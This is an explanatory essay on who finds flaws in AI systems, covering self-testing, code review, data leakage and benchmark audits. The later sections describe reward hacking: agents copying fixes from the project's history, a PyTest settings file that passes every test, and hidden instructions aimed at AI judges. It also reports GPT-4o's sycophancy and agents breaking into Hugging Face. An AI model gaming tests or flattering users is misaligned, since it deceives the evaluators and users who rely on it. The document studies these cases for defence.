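# Builders, Domain Experts and Outsiders: Who Finds Which Flaws in AI Systems

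## Who looks for AI flaws, and how their success is measured

An AI flaw is a property of an AI system, its code or its tests that leads to harmful, wrong or unintended results. The people who look for flaws include the engineers who built the system, colleagues who check their work, teams who deliberately attack the system, specialists such as doctors and lawyers, and ordinary users. AI systems now do part of this work too. Each group catches some flaws and misses others, so a developer or regulator who wants to know whether a system is sound has to decide whom to ask.

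The builder, meaning the person or organisation that designed, trained or programmed the system, is the obvious first choice to look for its flaws, but is rarely enough. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in a general-purpose system, especially when people use it in settings that nobody considered during development. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre notes, for example, that about a billion people use these systems, in tens of languages, and that a company's testing team probably doesn't have a fluent speaker of every one.

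### What counts as a flaw

Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as their broadest term, for conditions or behaviours that make it possible to violate a written or implied policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Safety engineers use "hazard", and security professionals use "vulnerability", for conditions that may lead to an incident.

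Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope set by the designers. Builders therefore write the standard by which others judge their work. Cattell and colleagues try to reduce this problem with an independent panel for disputes and a way to widen the scope when many people use a model for something its makers did not foresee.

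A single wrong output is usually not a flaw. Everyone expects a spam filter to let some messages through, so a report of one missed email is much less useful than a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter. But some errors are unacceptable even once, and deciding which ones takes case-by-case judgement.

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a coding error into its programming tool Claude Code. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had done things. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change passed several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of software test and everyday use by the company's own staff. Users' complaints prompted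 the investigation, and engineers then took more than a week to find the cause.

When The Guardian tried health questions on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, one summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A reader with no medical knowledge would have had little reason to report this advice. Futurism's *Dangerous Advice* notes that doctors recommend the exact opposite. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous, Search Engine Journal reported in January 2026. Google disputed the investigation, saying that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots.

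Unequal performance across groups hardly ever shows in a single output. British police search about 19 million custody photographs for faces that match an image, such as one from a street camera. The National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, tested the matching software for the Home Office. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the results states that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was on file. But at a lower accuracy setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. To see a gap like that, someone has to run many searches with known answers and sort the errors by group.

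A hidden tendency is a habit that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to a reward used in training a "Nerdy" personality, and notes that the habit did not show up as a drop in test scores. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* relays figures showing that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, that is nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a misplaced reward could instil a worse habit that is just as hard to notice.

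Tests have flaws too. SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of programming tasks for AI models, checks each solution with tests that the model cannot see. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that called for a single space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* covers an audit of problems that models often failed in that older benchmark. In at least 59.4% of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests can also pass half-finished solutions.

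### The finders and their labels

Builders test their own work as they go. Reviewing colleagues work for the same organisation and read the code or the results before release. A red team is assigned to make the system fail by acting as an adversary or a difficult user would. Domain specialists bring professional knowledge of the field where the system is used, such as medicine or law. Users come across flaws in daily life, and sometimes many of them search together in what is called a crowd audit. Bounty hunters look for flaws to earn money from standing offers that pay outsiders for valid reports.

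These roles overlap. "Red team" describes a task that almost anyone can do. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six public cases of red-teaming and found three types of team: handpicked experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, and language models.

Auditors classify audits by the examiner's relation to the builder, as described in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023). In a first-party audit, the organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, it pays outside experts, who get access to the algorithm or the data behind it. A third-party audit is done by someone with no contract with the builder, such as a journalist, an academic or a government agency. These categories don't depend on whether experts or users do the examining, since a company can ask its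 own staff to try a product or hire a crowd to do so.

People do not use these labels consistently. In product certification, the second party is the buyer. In a toy example from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the third party is a laboratory that belongs to neither the manufacturer nor the buyer. In AI, *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third-party" for organisations without a contract with the developer, as Li and colleagues do. Yet Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, observe that in most "third-party" algorithm audits today, the audited company pays the auditor. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone who paid for an audit. Longpre counts the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as a second party alongside OpenAI's own red-teaming network.

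Assessing AI systems involves a trade-off between access and independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that a company's statements about its own systems draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often cannot see enough to judge the risk. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) places second parties in between, with some privileged access and some of the same doubts about independence.

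### Four questions in place of "insider or outsider"

The trade-off is common but not inevitable, because "insider" and "outsider" combine four things that can vary separately: whether someone made the system, what they know, what they can see, and who can put pressure on them.

An examiner may have written all, part or none of an AI system. Examiners also have different kinds of knowledge, and having a lot of one kind does not make up for lacking another. Their access ranges from black-box use, where they see only inputs and outputs, to the model's internal workings, training data and logs. How much access helps depends on the flaw. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one received. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals when the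 auditors measured a gap between two groups. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the answer to one query as the answer to another.

Independence means freedom from pressure by the builder over what the examiner studies, concludes and publishes. It too comes in degrees, and Ghanem and Al-Bander rank auditors on four levels by who controls them. At the lowest level, people check their own work. At the second, the checking is done by another team that answers to the same managers, and at the third by an outside firm that the audited company pays. At the highest level, someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. Influence can also come through channels other than payment, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns more generally that conflicts of interest can compromise third-party audits.

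Most people would call a doctor on an AI lab's payroll an insider. She did not build the model and may know little about machine learning, but she knows medicine, can probably try unreleased versions, and depends on the lab for her salary. She needs only her medical knowledge to recognise the bad advice on pancreatic cancer, but her salary matters a lot if the lab would rather not publish what she found.

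A rival lab's engineer is almost the opposite. He did not help build the system, understands such models as well as its builders do, and has no more access to it than a customer. The builder has no power over him, although his own employer may profit from a damaging report. He is an outsider, but he may well share the builders' training and habits of thought, so he would probably miss the same medical errors they missed.

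A former lab employee who now works for an evaluator remembers where the old problems were, but she may be examining work she helped write. Her present access depends on what the lab grants her new employer, and she may still own shares in the lab or hope to go back. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between industry and audit work. These periods protect independence but also keep recent inside knowledge away from the auditor.

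Outside investigators can have limited access even when they work at the builder's offices. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three external researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues write that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

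### Measuring what a finder contributes

The basic measure is the detection rate, which is the number of distinct known flaws an examiner finds divided by the total number of known flaws. An examiner who flags everything would get a perfect score, so the detection rate should be reported alongside false alarms, which are reports that turn out not to describe a real flaw. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to publish such a rate wherever someone has measured their performance.

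A unique find is a flaw that one group found and the others missed. Severity ratings separate minor quirks, such as a stray mention of a goblin, from dangerous medical advice, though no single scale does this well. Academics who advised Longpre and colleagues wanted ratings to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. Cost per valid find is the total expense divided by the number of distinct real flaws found. The expense should include fees, computing and the hours staff spend sorting reports.

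The raw count of reports is the easiest number for organisations to publish, but it is a poor measure of success because many reports may describe one flaw. Complaints about Claude Code, for example, looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, but Anthropic eventually traced them to three separate changes.

Crowds and experts also differ in effort. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowds had limited time and mostly stayed with kinds of harm that were easy to produce, while experts had more time and searched in more depth. A high count of flaws from a crowd may therefore reflect where it searched more than how well it searched.

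Nobody knows the true number of flaws, so every detection rate depends on an estimate of it. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of these broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 broken. Suppose the 249 include all of the 200. Then the agents' detection rate was 80% if the engineers were right, but the engineers raised 49 false alarms if the agents were right. Neither count includes any broken tasks the filter may have missed among the other 445.

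Software testers have borrowed a method from ecology to estimate how likely they are to find a new kind of flaw. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats testing as the discovery of species. If *n* tests have turned up *f*₁ kinds of flaw exactly once each, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is roughly *f*₁/*n*. With ten such kinds in 2,000 tests, the chance is about 0.5%, so the next discovery would take about 200 more tests on average. The estimate covers only flaws that this way of testing can reach, and it suits automated tests better than human testers, who change their approach as they learn. A red team with no medical knowledge could keep finding the same few flaws and wrongly conclude that few remain, because it had missed the errors in medical answers.

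The order in which teams search also distorts comparisons of how many flaws they find. If a system has 80 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 20% chance, the first team will find about 76. Suppose the builder repairs those, and an equally skilled team searches for the remaining 8 easy flaws and 16 hard ones. It will find about 10. The first team's count is more than seven times higher only because it searched first.

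In an invented example, a company asks three groups to examine the same version of a medical chatbot at the same time, and together they find 36 distinct flaws.

| Group | Reports | False alarms | Distinct real flaws | Unique finds | Serious unique finds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 120 | 12 | 1 | 0 | $24,000 |
| Red team | 60 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 3 | $48,000 |
| Doctors | 20 | 2 | 14 | 10 | 6 | $28,000 |

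The users sent in 83% of the reports, but without them the company would have missed only one minor flaw. The doctors sent in 4% and found six serious flaws that everyone else missed. Cost per valid find doesn't show this difference, because it is $2,000 for every group. Cost per unique find is $24,000 for the users, $4,000 for the red team and $2,800 for the doctors.

Users' low number of unique finds doesn't show that they are poor at finding flaws. The red team, but not the doctors, also reported nine of the twelve flaws users found. Without the red team, the same user reports would have contained ten unique finds, so any calculation of a group's value has to include its overlap with the other groups.

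## Why builders miss flaws in their own work, and which ones they find best

That comparison leaves out the chatbot's own engineers, who in practice would have searched first and repaired much of what they found. Yet software engineering has an old rule, set down by Myers in 1979, that programmers should avoid testing their own programs. Four mechanisms could justify it: programmers read what they meant to write, run tests they expect to pass, build the same wrong assumption into both the system and its test, and want to release the product. The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven, and some of it applies to everyone who tests software, not just builders.

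### Reading what one meant to write

People who know a text well can read it without looking closely at each word. The psychologists Daneman and Stainton (1993) tested whether this makes authors poor proofreaders, as Burgoyne (2019) describes in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, some proofread their own essay. Others proofread another student's essay, either without having seen it before or after reading a correct version three times. The experimenters had added errors to the essays, such as "student like" for "student life", and told the students about them.

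In Daneman and Stainton's study, students proofreading their own essays found 20% fewer errors than students proofreading someone else's essay that they had got to know beforehand. They also did worse than students seeing the essay for the first time. Familiarity wasn't harmful in itself, because students who had read a correct version of someone else's essay found 7% more errors than students new to it. Daneman and Stainton's explanation was that the writers knew their own essays so well that they read only some of the words and filled in the rest from memory. When students had to wait two weeks before proofreading, they did as well on their own essays as others did on an essay they had got to know, which suggests that a long enough break works about as well as a new reader.

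Other experiments make this less clear. In the 1980s, Levy and colleagues found that readers who had already seen a correct version of a passage worked faster and caught about 10% more typing errors. They were also better at catching real words in the wrong place, such as "sail" for "sale". In a later experiment, a computer inserted errors into the small grammatical words of participants' own passages and other people's. The results supported the opposite view, that knowing your own text makes a foreign error easier to notice. Burgoyne noted in 2019 that nobody had yet rigorously tested the mechanism that Daneman and Stainton proposed.

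In Daneman and Stainton's study the experimenters planted the errors, so the writers were looking for slips they had not made. Someone who doesn't know how to spell a word won't notice her misspelling after two weeks either. The result therefore applies best to slips in things that people at AI companies write and reread, such as code, instructions to a model and test questions. It applies much less to a model's behaviour, because nobody wrote that behaviour down and its builders have no memory of a text to fill in the gaps.

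### Running tests that should pass

Psychologists call the habit of checking an idea with cases that would confirm it a "positive test strategy". *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments on this habit. People of varying expertise tested programs against a specification, the document that sets out what a program should do, and they tended to test only the functions it described. For example, if a form should accept ages from 18 to 99, such a tester might enter 30 and 65 but not 17, -4 or "forty". Greater expertise and more complete specifications reduced the habit only partly.

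*Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005) reports that for every test that challenges the program, about four are meant to show that it works. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and still mostly ran tests they expected to pass.

A four-to-one ratio isn't necessarily a mistake. If most users stay on the ordinary paths through a program, most tests probably should too, and a test that someone expects to pass can still fail. But testers who hardly ever leave those paths can miss most of the bugs. *How do students test software units?* (2021) describes an earlier study of a programming course in which teachers graded students' tests by branch coverage, the share of a program's decision branches that the tests run. The tests reached 95.4% coverage on average but detected only 13.6% of the bugs in the students'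 programs. Almost all the students had tested only the default scenario. The grading probably made this worse, since it rewarded them for running each branch and not for finding bugs. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, links confirmation bias in testing by working programmers to more defects in released software.

Teasley and colleagues compared levels of expertise and kinds of specification, but did not compare builders with other testers. Their results are good evidence that people test in a biased way, but weak evidence that builders do so more than anyone else, since a newcomer given the same specification may well run the same tests.

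### One wrong assumption in both system and test

Authorship matters more when the builder has misunderstood something. A programmer who misreads a requirement writes the wrong code, then writes a test that expects the wrong result, and the test passes. She can miss the error even when she is careful and well rested. A model that checks its own output can fail in the same way.

Suppose a programmer misreads 10 of 100 requirements. If she also writes the tests, all 10 errors can pass. If a colleague writes the tests and misreads 10 requirements at random, on average they will both misread only one, and only there can an error pass because both of them misunderstood. The colleague helps less if some requirements are ambiguous, because both people are likely to misread the same ones, or if the specification leaves something out. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software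 testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman had testers talk through their reasoning as they worked, and concluded that the specification drives the hypotheses that testers think of checking.

AI developers can build the same assumption into a model and its test, even when the code has no errors. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic, or too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users to compare it with the old one. The measures it uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

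The training and the test both used people's approval as the measure of a good answer. But people also approve of agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in the test.

### A stake in the release

Builders usually have more to lose from a delay than other examiners. This probably affects what they look for or report at least sometimes, but there is less direct evidence for it, and that evidence is mixed.

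Researchers interviewed staff at three medium-sized companies that made software for engineers, and sorted the defects reported in 2008 by each reporter's job. At one company, colleagues who represented the customer demonstrated new features to the developers, rather than the other way around. The company preferred this partly because it kept developers from hiding quality problems.

At another of the companies, a stake in the product made people push harder for repairs. Project engineers, many of them responsible for a particular customer, belonged to the group that gave its defects the highest priority. The chief executive sometimes demanded an immediate fix for a defect that was holding up an invoice. Some colleagues thought the engineers exaggerated priorities to win resources for their own projects. People with a stake may rate a flaw too low to meet a deadline or too high to satisfy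 an unhappy customer, so their severity ratings need checking.

### What builders find best

The same three companies provide the best evidence in favour of builders. Each fixed a larger share of the defects reported by developers than of those reported by any other group of employees.

| Company | Share of developers' reports fixed | Share of specialist testers' reports fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 58% |
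| B | 82% | No specialist testers |
| C | 57% | 36% |

The specialists at company C were two outside consultants who filed many reports in a few months. Many of these reports were still open about eight months after the consultants finished. Managers told the researchers that specialist testers could find many defects, but that the defects did not always matter much to users.

Developers' reports have a high fix rate partly because developers repair their own finds. The developer who reported a defect also fixed it in 25% of cases at company B and 21% at company C. Their reports are also easier to act on because, according to one manager, developers often understand how to fix a defect by the time they report it. The high fix rate therefore doesn't prove that developers find more important flaws. At company A their reports had some of the lowest priorities, and at companies A and C they reported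 the fewest defects per person.

The databases also leave out much of what developers caught, because developers usually fixed defects while programming and never recorded them. The researchers didn't know how many hours each group spent testing, so nobody can work out detection rates or cost per find from this study. Crashes and wrong calculations were rare, and the companies often caught them quickly. But all three had seen features that worked correctly yet didn't fit how customers worked. At two of the companies, many defects went unnoticed until sales staff and consultants prepared to demonstrate a new release and tried to use it as a customer would.

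By analogy, AI builders are probably good at catching broken code, failed training runs and sudden drops in test scores, but less likely to notice when an answer that looks fine is useless or dangerous to the person who asked for it.

Builders are also best placed to explain a flaw once someone has noticed it. In the Claude Code case, some users complained that the tool was forgetful and repeated itself, and others that their usage limits ran out too fast. Users would have had little chance of connecting the two problems, but Anthropic believes both came from the same bug. Each time the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning, it could no longer reuse work it had stored, so each request used up more of the customer's allowance.

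Two other changes confused matters further because, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the three affected different groups of users on different schedules. One of the three, according to LeadDev, was an instruction of 16 April that limited the model to 25 words between uses of software tools. It measurably reduced the quality of the model's code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

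Even so, Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the deletion bug, partly because an unrelated experiment on the company's internal servers made their set-up different from their customers'. A separate change to how the tool displayed the model's reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Builders know how a system is supposed to behave and can inspect it to see why it doesn't, but they may be the least likely to use it under ordinary conditions.

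Builders' knowledge of the design can also mislead them. According to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, confirmation bias sometimes leads programmers to settle on the wrong cause of a failure.

### Missing a flaw and releasing it anyway

Anthropic says its reviews and tests failed to reveal the deletion bug. The GPT-4o release is more complicated, because some people at OpenAI did notice that something was wrong.

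The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

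Before the release, OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some experienced staff who tried it by hand worried about a change in its tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off, but their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

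These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update, and it went ahead with the launch, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had tried the model.

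He is probably right, but the company also failed to see the flaw. None of the required tests measured it, and the testers who felt uneasy had not named it, so the company dismissed a vague warning. Whether that was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and OpenAI has not published that figure. If testers had doubts about every update, those doubts carried little information, but if they rarely had doubts, the warning justified at least a few days' delay to find out what felt off.

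These two failures need different remedies, and OpenAI announced some of each. To find more flaws, it planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. To dismiss fewer of them, it committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B results look good. Previously, the safety tests that could block a release had focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

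Before a company hires more testers, it should find out whether it more often misses flaws or leaves known ones unrepaired. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and staff notice 60 before release but repair only half of those, so 70 reach users. If better testers noticed 80 and the company still repaired only half, 60 would reach users. If the company kept its original testers and repaired four-fifths of the flaws they found, 52 would.

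## Independent review of code and of test results

If a company's main problem is missing flaws, an obvious remedy is to have someone else read the work. A second reader has no memory of what the author meant to write and may understand the specification differently. Software engineers have measured how much this helps since the 1970s. Their results apply fairly well to the code that AI companies write to train and test models, but poorly to the models themselves.

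### From formal inspection to code review

The classic procedure is the formal inspection, which Fagan described in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, drawing on experience at IBM. It takes about four people. A designer, a programmer and a tester each examine the work from the point of view of their own job, and a moderator runs the meeting. Fagan preferred a moderator from an unrelated project, to preserve objectivity.

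The team starts with an overview of the design. Each member then studies the documents alone, with a checklist of the errors that recent inspections found most often. At the meeting, a reader (usually the programmer) explains how he will implement the design, covering every branch of the logic at least once. When a question from the others exposes an error, the moderator notes it and moves on, because the team is there to find errors, not solve them. The author then repairs the errors, and the moderator checks that all of them are resolved. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

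The programmer's explanation can reveal, before he writes any code, that he has understood the design differently from the designer. Later experiments in industry also support using separate viewpoints. Teams whose members each read code from a different perspective found more distinct defects, with less effort, than teams that worked from checklists.

Fagan's best result came from a program that two programmers wrote for the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 82% of its known errors and tests found the rest, with none turning up in the first six months of use. In IBM's own systems software, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors. These are a company's accounts of its own projects, not controlled trials. IBM also compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are informal reviews where the author runs the meeting. The inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing, but the two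 samples were different pieces of work.

Inspection is slow. Fagan suggested preparing at 125 lines of code an hour and meeting at 150, so four people would spend about 59 person-hours on 1,000 lines before any repairs. A typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch could require some 1,500 inspections, and researchers estimated that inspections lengthened one release from 60 weeks to 70. The meetings may not have been worth the delay. In a study of 50 industrial design inspections, only about 5% of the defects first came to light at the meeting, though another estimate was 25%. Fagan had earlier thought that people found far more errors at the meeting than in preparation.

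Most teams now use a lighter procedure. A programmer submits a change, which may be only a few lines long, and a colleague compares the old and new versions. The colleague comments, the programmer revises, and the change goes into the product once the colleague approves it. In a 2017 survey of 240 development teams, 90% of those that reviewed code did so change by change.

The evidence is mixed on how many bugs this lighter review misses. Data from more than 12,000 projects suggest that formal inspections find 60% to 65% of hidden defects and informal ones find less than half, but a case study found that light reviews caught as many bugs as formal inspections for less money. Reviewers also do more than find bugs. In some studies, up to 75% of their comments were about how easy the code would be to maintain rather than whether it worked.

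### Reading code against running it

Myers published *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* in 1978, a year before he set down the rule against testing one's own programs. He asked 59 experienced professionals to look for errors in a small program, using seven methods. Reading the code in a group was about as effective as running the program. Judged by both errors found and cost, the best methods had two people test the program separately and then pool their findings.

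Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a larger experiment with 32 professionals from NASA and a contractor and 42 advanced students. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults, some left by the original programmers and others planted. Each participant examined three programs, using a different method for each. Nobody examined a program they had written, so the experiment measures how well independent reviewers do but does not compare them with the original programmers.

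Code readers never ran the program. They worked out what each small piece did, combined the pieces into an account of the whole, and compared that account with the specification. Functional testers ran the program without seeing its code, much like an outsider with black-box access. Structural testers read the code, wrote tests to run every statement in it, and saw the specification only afterwards. These are the professionals' results:

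| Method | Average faults found per program | Average faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 3.33 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 |

Code reading did best among the professionals, even though they were most used to functional testing and the code had no explanatory comments. Among the students, it did no better than functional testing.

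The methods also found different kinds of faults. Code readers caught nearly half of the interface faults, in which one part of a program is written with a wrong assumption about another, while each group of testers caught less than a third. Functional testers caught about two-thirds of the control faults, which send a program down the wrong path, while the others caught less than half. Structural testers had the most trouble with missing code, because tests designed to run every statement can't run statements that were never written. The security researcher Finifter similarly found that manual code review of web applications was more effective than black-box testing, but that the two complemented each other.

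Basili and Selby's testers reported only 70% of the faults that were visible in their own output. One program could print the error message "word to long", and nearly three-quarters of the testers whose tests exposed the spelling mistake failed to report it. This is a good reason for a second person to read both the code and the test results. In an AI evaluation, that means reading what the model did as well as its score.

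Later experiments did not settle which method is best. *Applying meta analytical procedures to software engineering experiments* combined a series of them and found the results too varied to support a single reliable conclusion. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, explain that small programs and student testers make an experiment easier to control, but the results may not hold for professionals who test large systems.

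### How much reviewers differ

The choice of reviewer may matter more than the choice of method. Myers found "tremendous" variability among his participants. In Basili and Selby's experiment, people found 50% of a program's faults on average, but individual sessions ranged from none to all. Some of that range reflects easier programs and better methods, but much of it remained among people who used the same method.

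Reviewers are not very good at judging what share of the faults they have found. The professionals found about 50% of the faults but believed they had found 75%. Code readers' estimates followed their actual success fairly closely, but functional testers' estimates were unrelated to theirs. An outside tester's confidence is therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain.

Experience explained little of the variation in how many faults participants found. All three groups worked on one of the programs, a text formatter with nine faults. The professionals, who averaged ten years of experience, found an average of 4.2 faults. The two groups of students, who averaged less than two years, found 4.1 and 3.2. Senior professionals found more faults per program than junior ones (5.0 against 3.9), but across the experiment the correlation between years of experience and faults found was only 0.22, so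 experience accounted for about 5% of the variation and was more closely related to speed.

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand for security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. No developer found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

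Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities in that experiment also tended to report more false ones. Some reviewers may be quicker to report a suspicion, so a high detection rate does not always mean better judgement.

A reviewer can miss a flaw because she isn't thinking about it or because she wouldn't recognise it. Another experiment tested developers on code that failed to check users' input properly. Many who missed the vulnerability at first could identify it once the researchers warned them it was there, but 60 participants still could not. A checklist might be enough for people who already know what the flaw looks like, but those 60 needed training or a colleague with different knowledge.

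Reviewers in large projects raise a wide range of security concerns. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and PHP, two open-source projects, and found concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. Reviewers could still have missed most of the weaknesses in each category. A study of missed problems in Chromium, the open-source browser project, found that reviewers tended to overlook those that required specialised knowledge of the programming language or the domain.

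### Data leakage

AI researchers' code can run without visible errors and still produce a false result. One cause is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. Developers normally hold back some data to test a model on cases it has not seen. If the model was trained on information about those cases, its score will be too high.

Suppose a hospital has ten X-rays from each of 100 patients, and a researcher divides the 1,000 images at random, 800 for training and 200 for testing. Nearly every patient in the test will also appear in the training data. The model can score well by recognising patients whose diagnosis it has already seen, but will do worse on new patients. The researcher hoped for a high score, so she has little reason to question it. A reviewer who asks how she divided the images could find the flaw in minutes.

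In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, surveyed earlier findings of leakage in research that used machine learning and counted 294 affected papers across 17 fields. They also re-analysed studies that predicted civil wars, some of which had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one of these studies, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

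Outsiders need the data, and ideally the code, to do this kind of work. They usually have neither for a commercial language model, so they can't check whether its training data included the questions in a public test.

AI agents, which can open files and run commands, may also find the answers during the test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a model claimed to score 81.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the project's history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

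### Audits of AI benchmarks

OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found many tests that rejected correct solutions. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for tests that a model could pass without doing the task.

In SWE-bench, an agent receives a description of a real software problem and submits a change to the code, which the benchmark checks with a testing tool called PyTest. Before the check, the benchmark restores the official test files in case the agent has altered them, but it leaves any new files in place. PyTest automatically loads a settings file with the right name, so an agent can add one containing nine lines of code that turn every result into a pass.

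The benchmark is flawed because it relies on results from a place where the agent can add files. PyTest itself works as its developers intended. The flaw resembles the interface faults in Basili and Selby's experiment, which code readers caught more often than testers did, though even the readers missed more than half.

Wang and colleagues sorted known cases of cheating into eight classes of flaw. These include answers stored within the agent's reach, scoring that rewards keywords, and AI judges that an agent can manipulate by hiding instructions in its answer. They used these classes to write 30 questions for benchmark designers, much as Fagan gave his inspectors lists of common errors.

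They also built BenchJack, a tool that directs an AI coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write a program that scores as high as possible without solving any tasks. To keep the attacks realistic, they limited the program to information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its programs got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The scores are stronger evidence than the count, because some of the flaws would be harmless on their own. Unnecessary internet access, for example, helps an agent cheat only if there is something useful to find online. A reviewer's comment might also be a false alarm, whereas there is little doubt that a flaw is real when a program uses it to get full marks without doing the work.

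Many researchers had presumably used these benchmarks before the audit. But people who run a benchmark usually want to know how good a model is, so they have little reason to read the scoring code as an attacker would.

Some of the benchmarks were fairly easy to repair. Wang and colleagues alternately attacked and repaired four that had no fatal design flaws. The share of tasks on which BenchJack could cheat fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two benchmarks it reached zero within three rounds. An attacker who thinks of a ninth class of flaw might still succeed.

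*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives a much lower figure for a different set of benchmarks. Three AI models tried to cheat on 1,968 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and succeeded on 323, or 16%. One collection, SETA, accounted for 238 of the 323. Many of the tasks had several loopholes, so closing one would not have been enough to prevent cheating.

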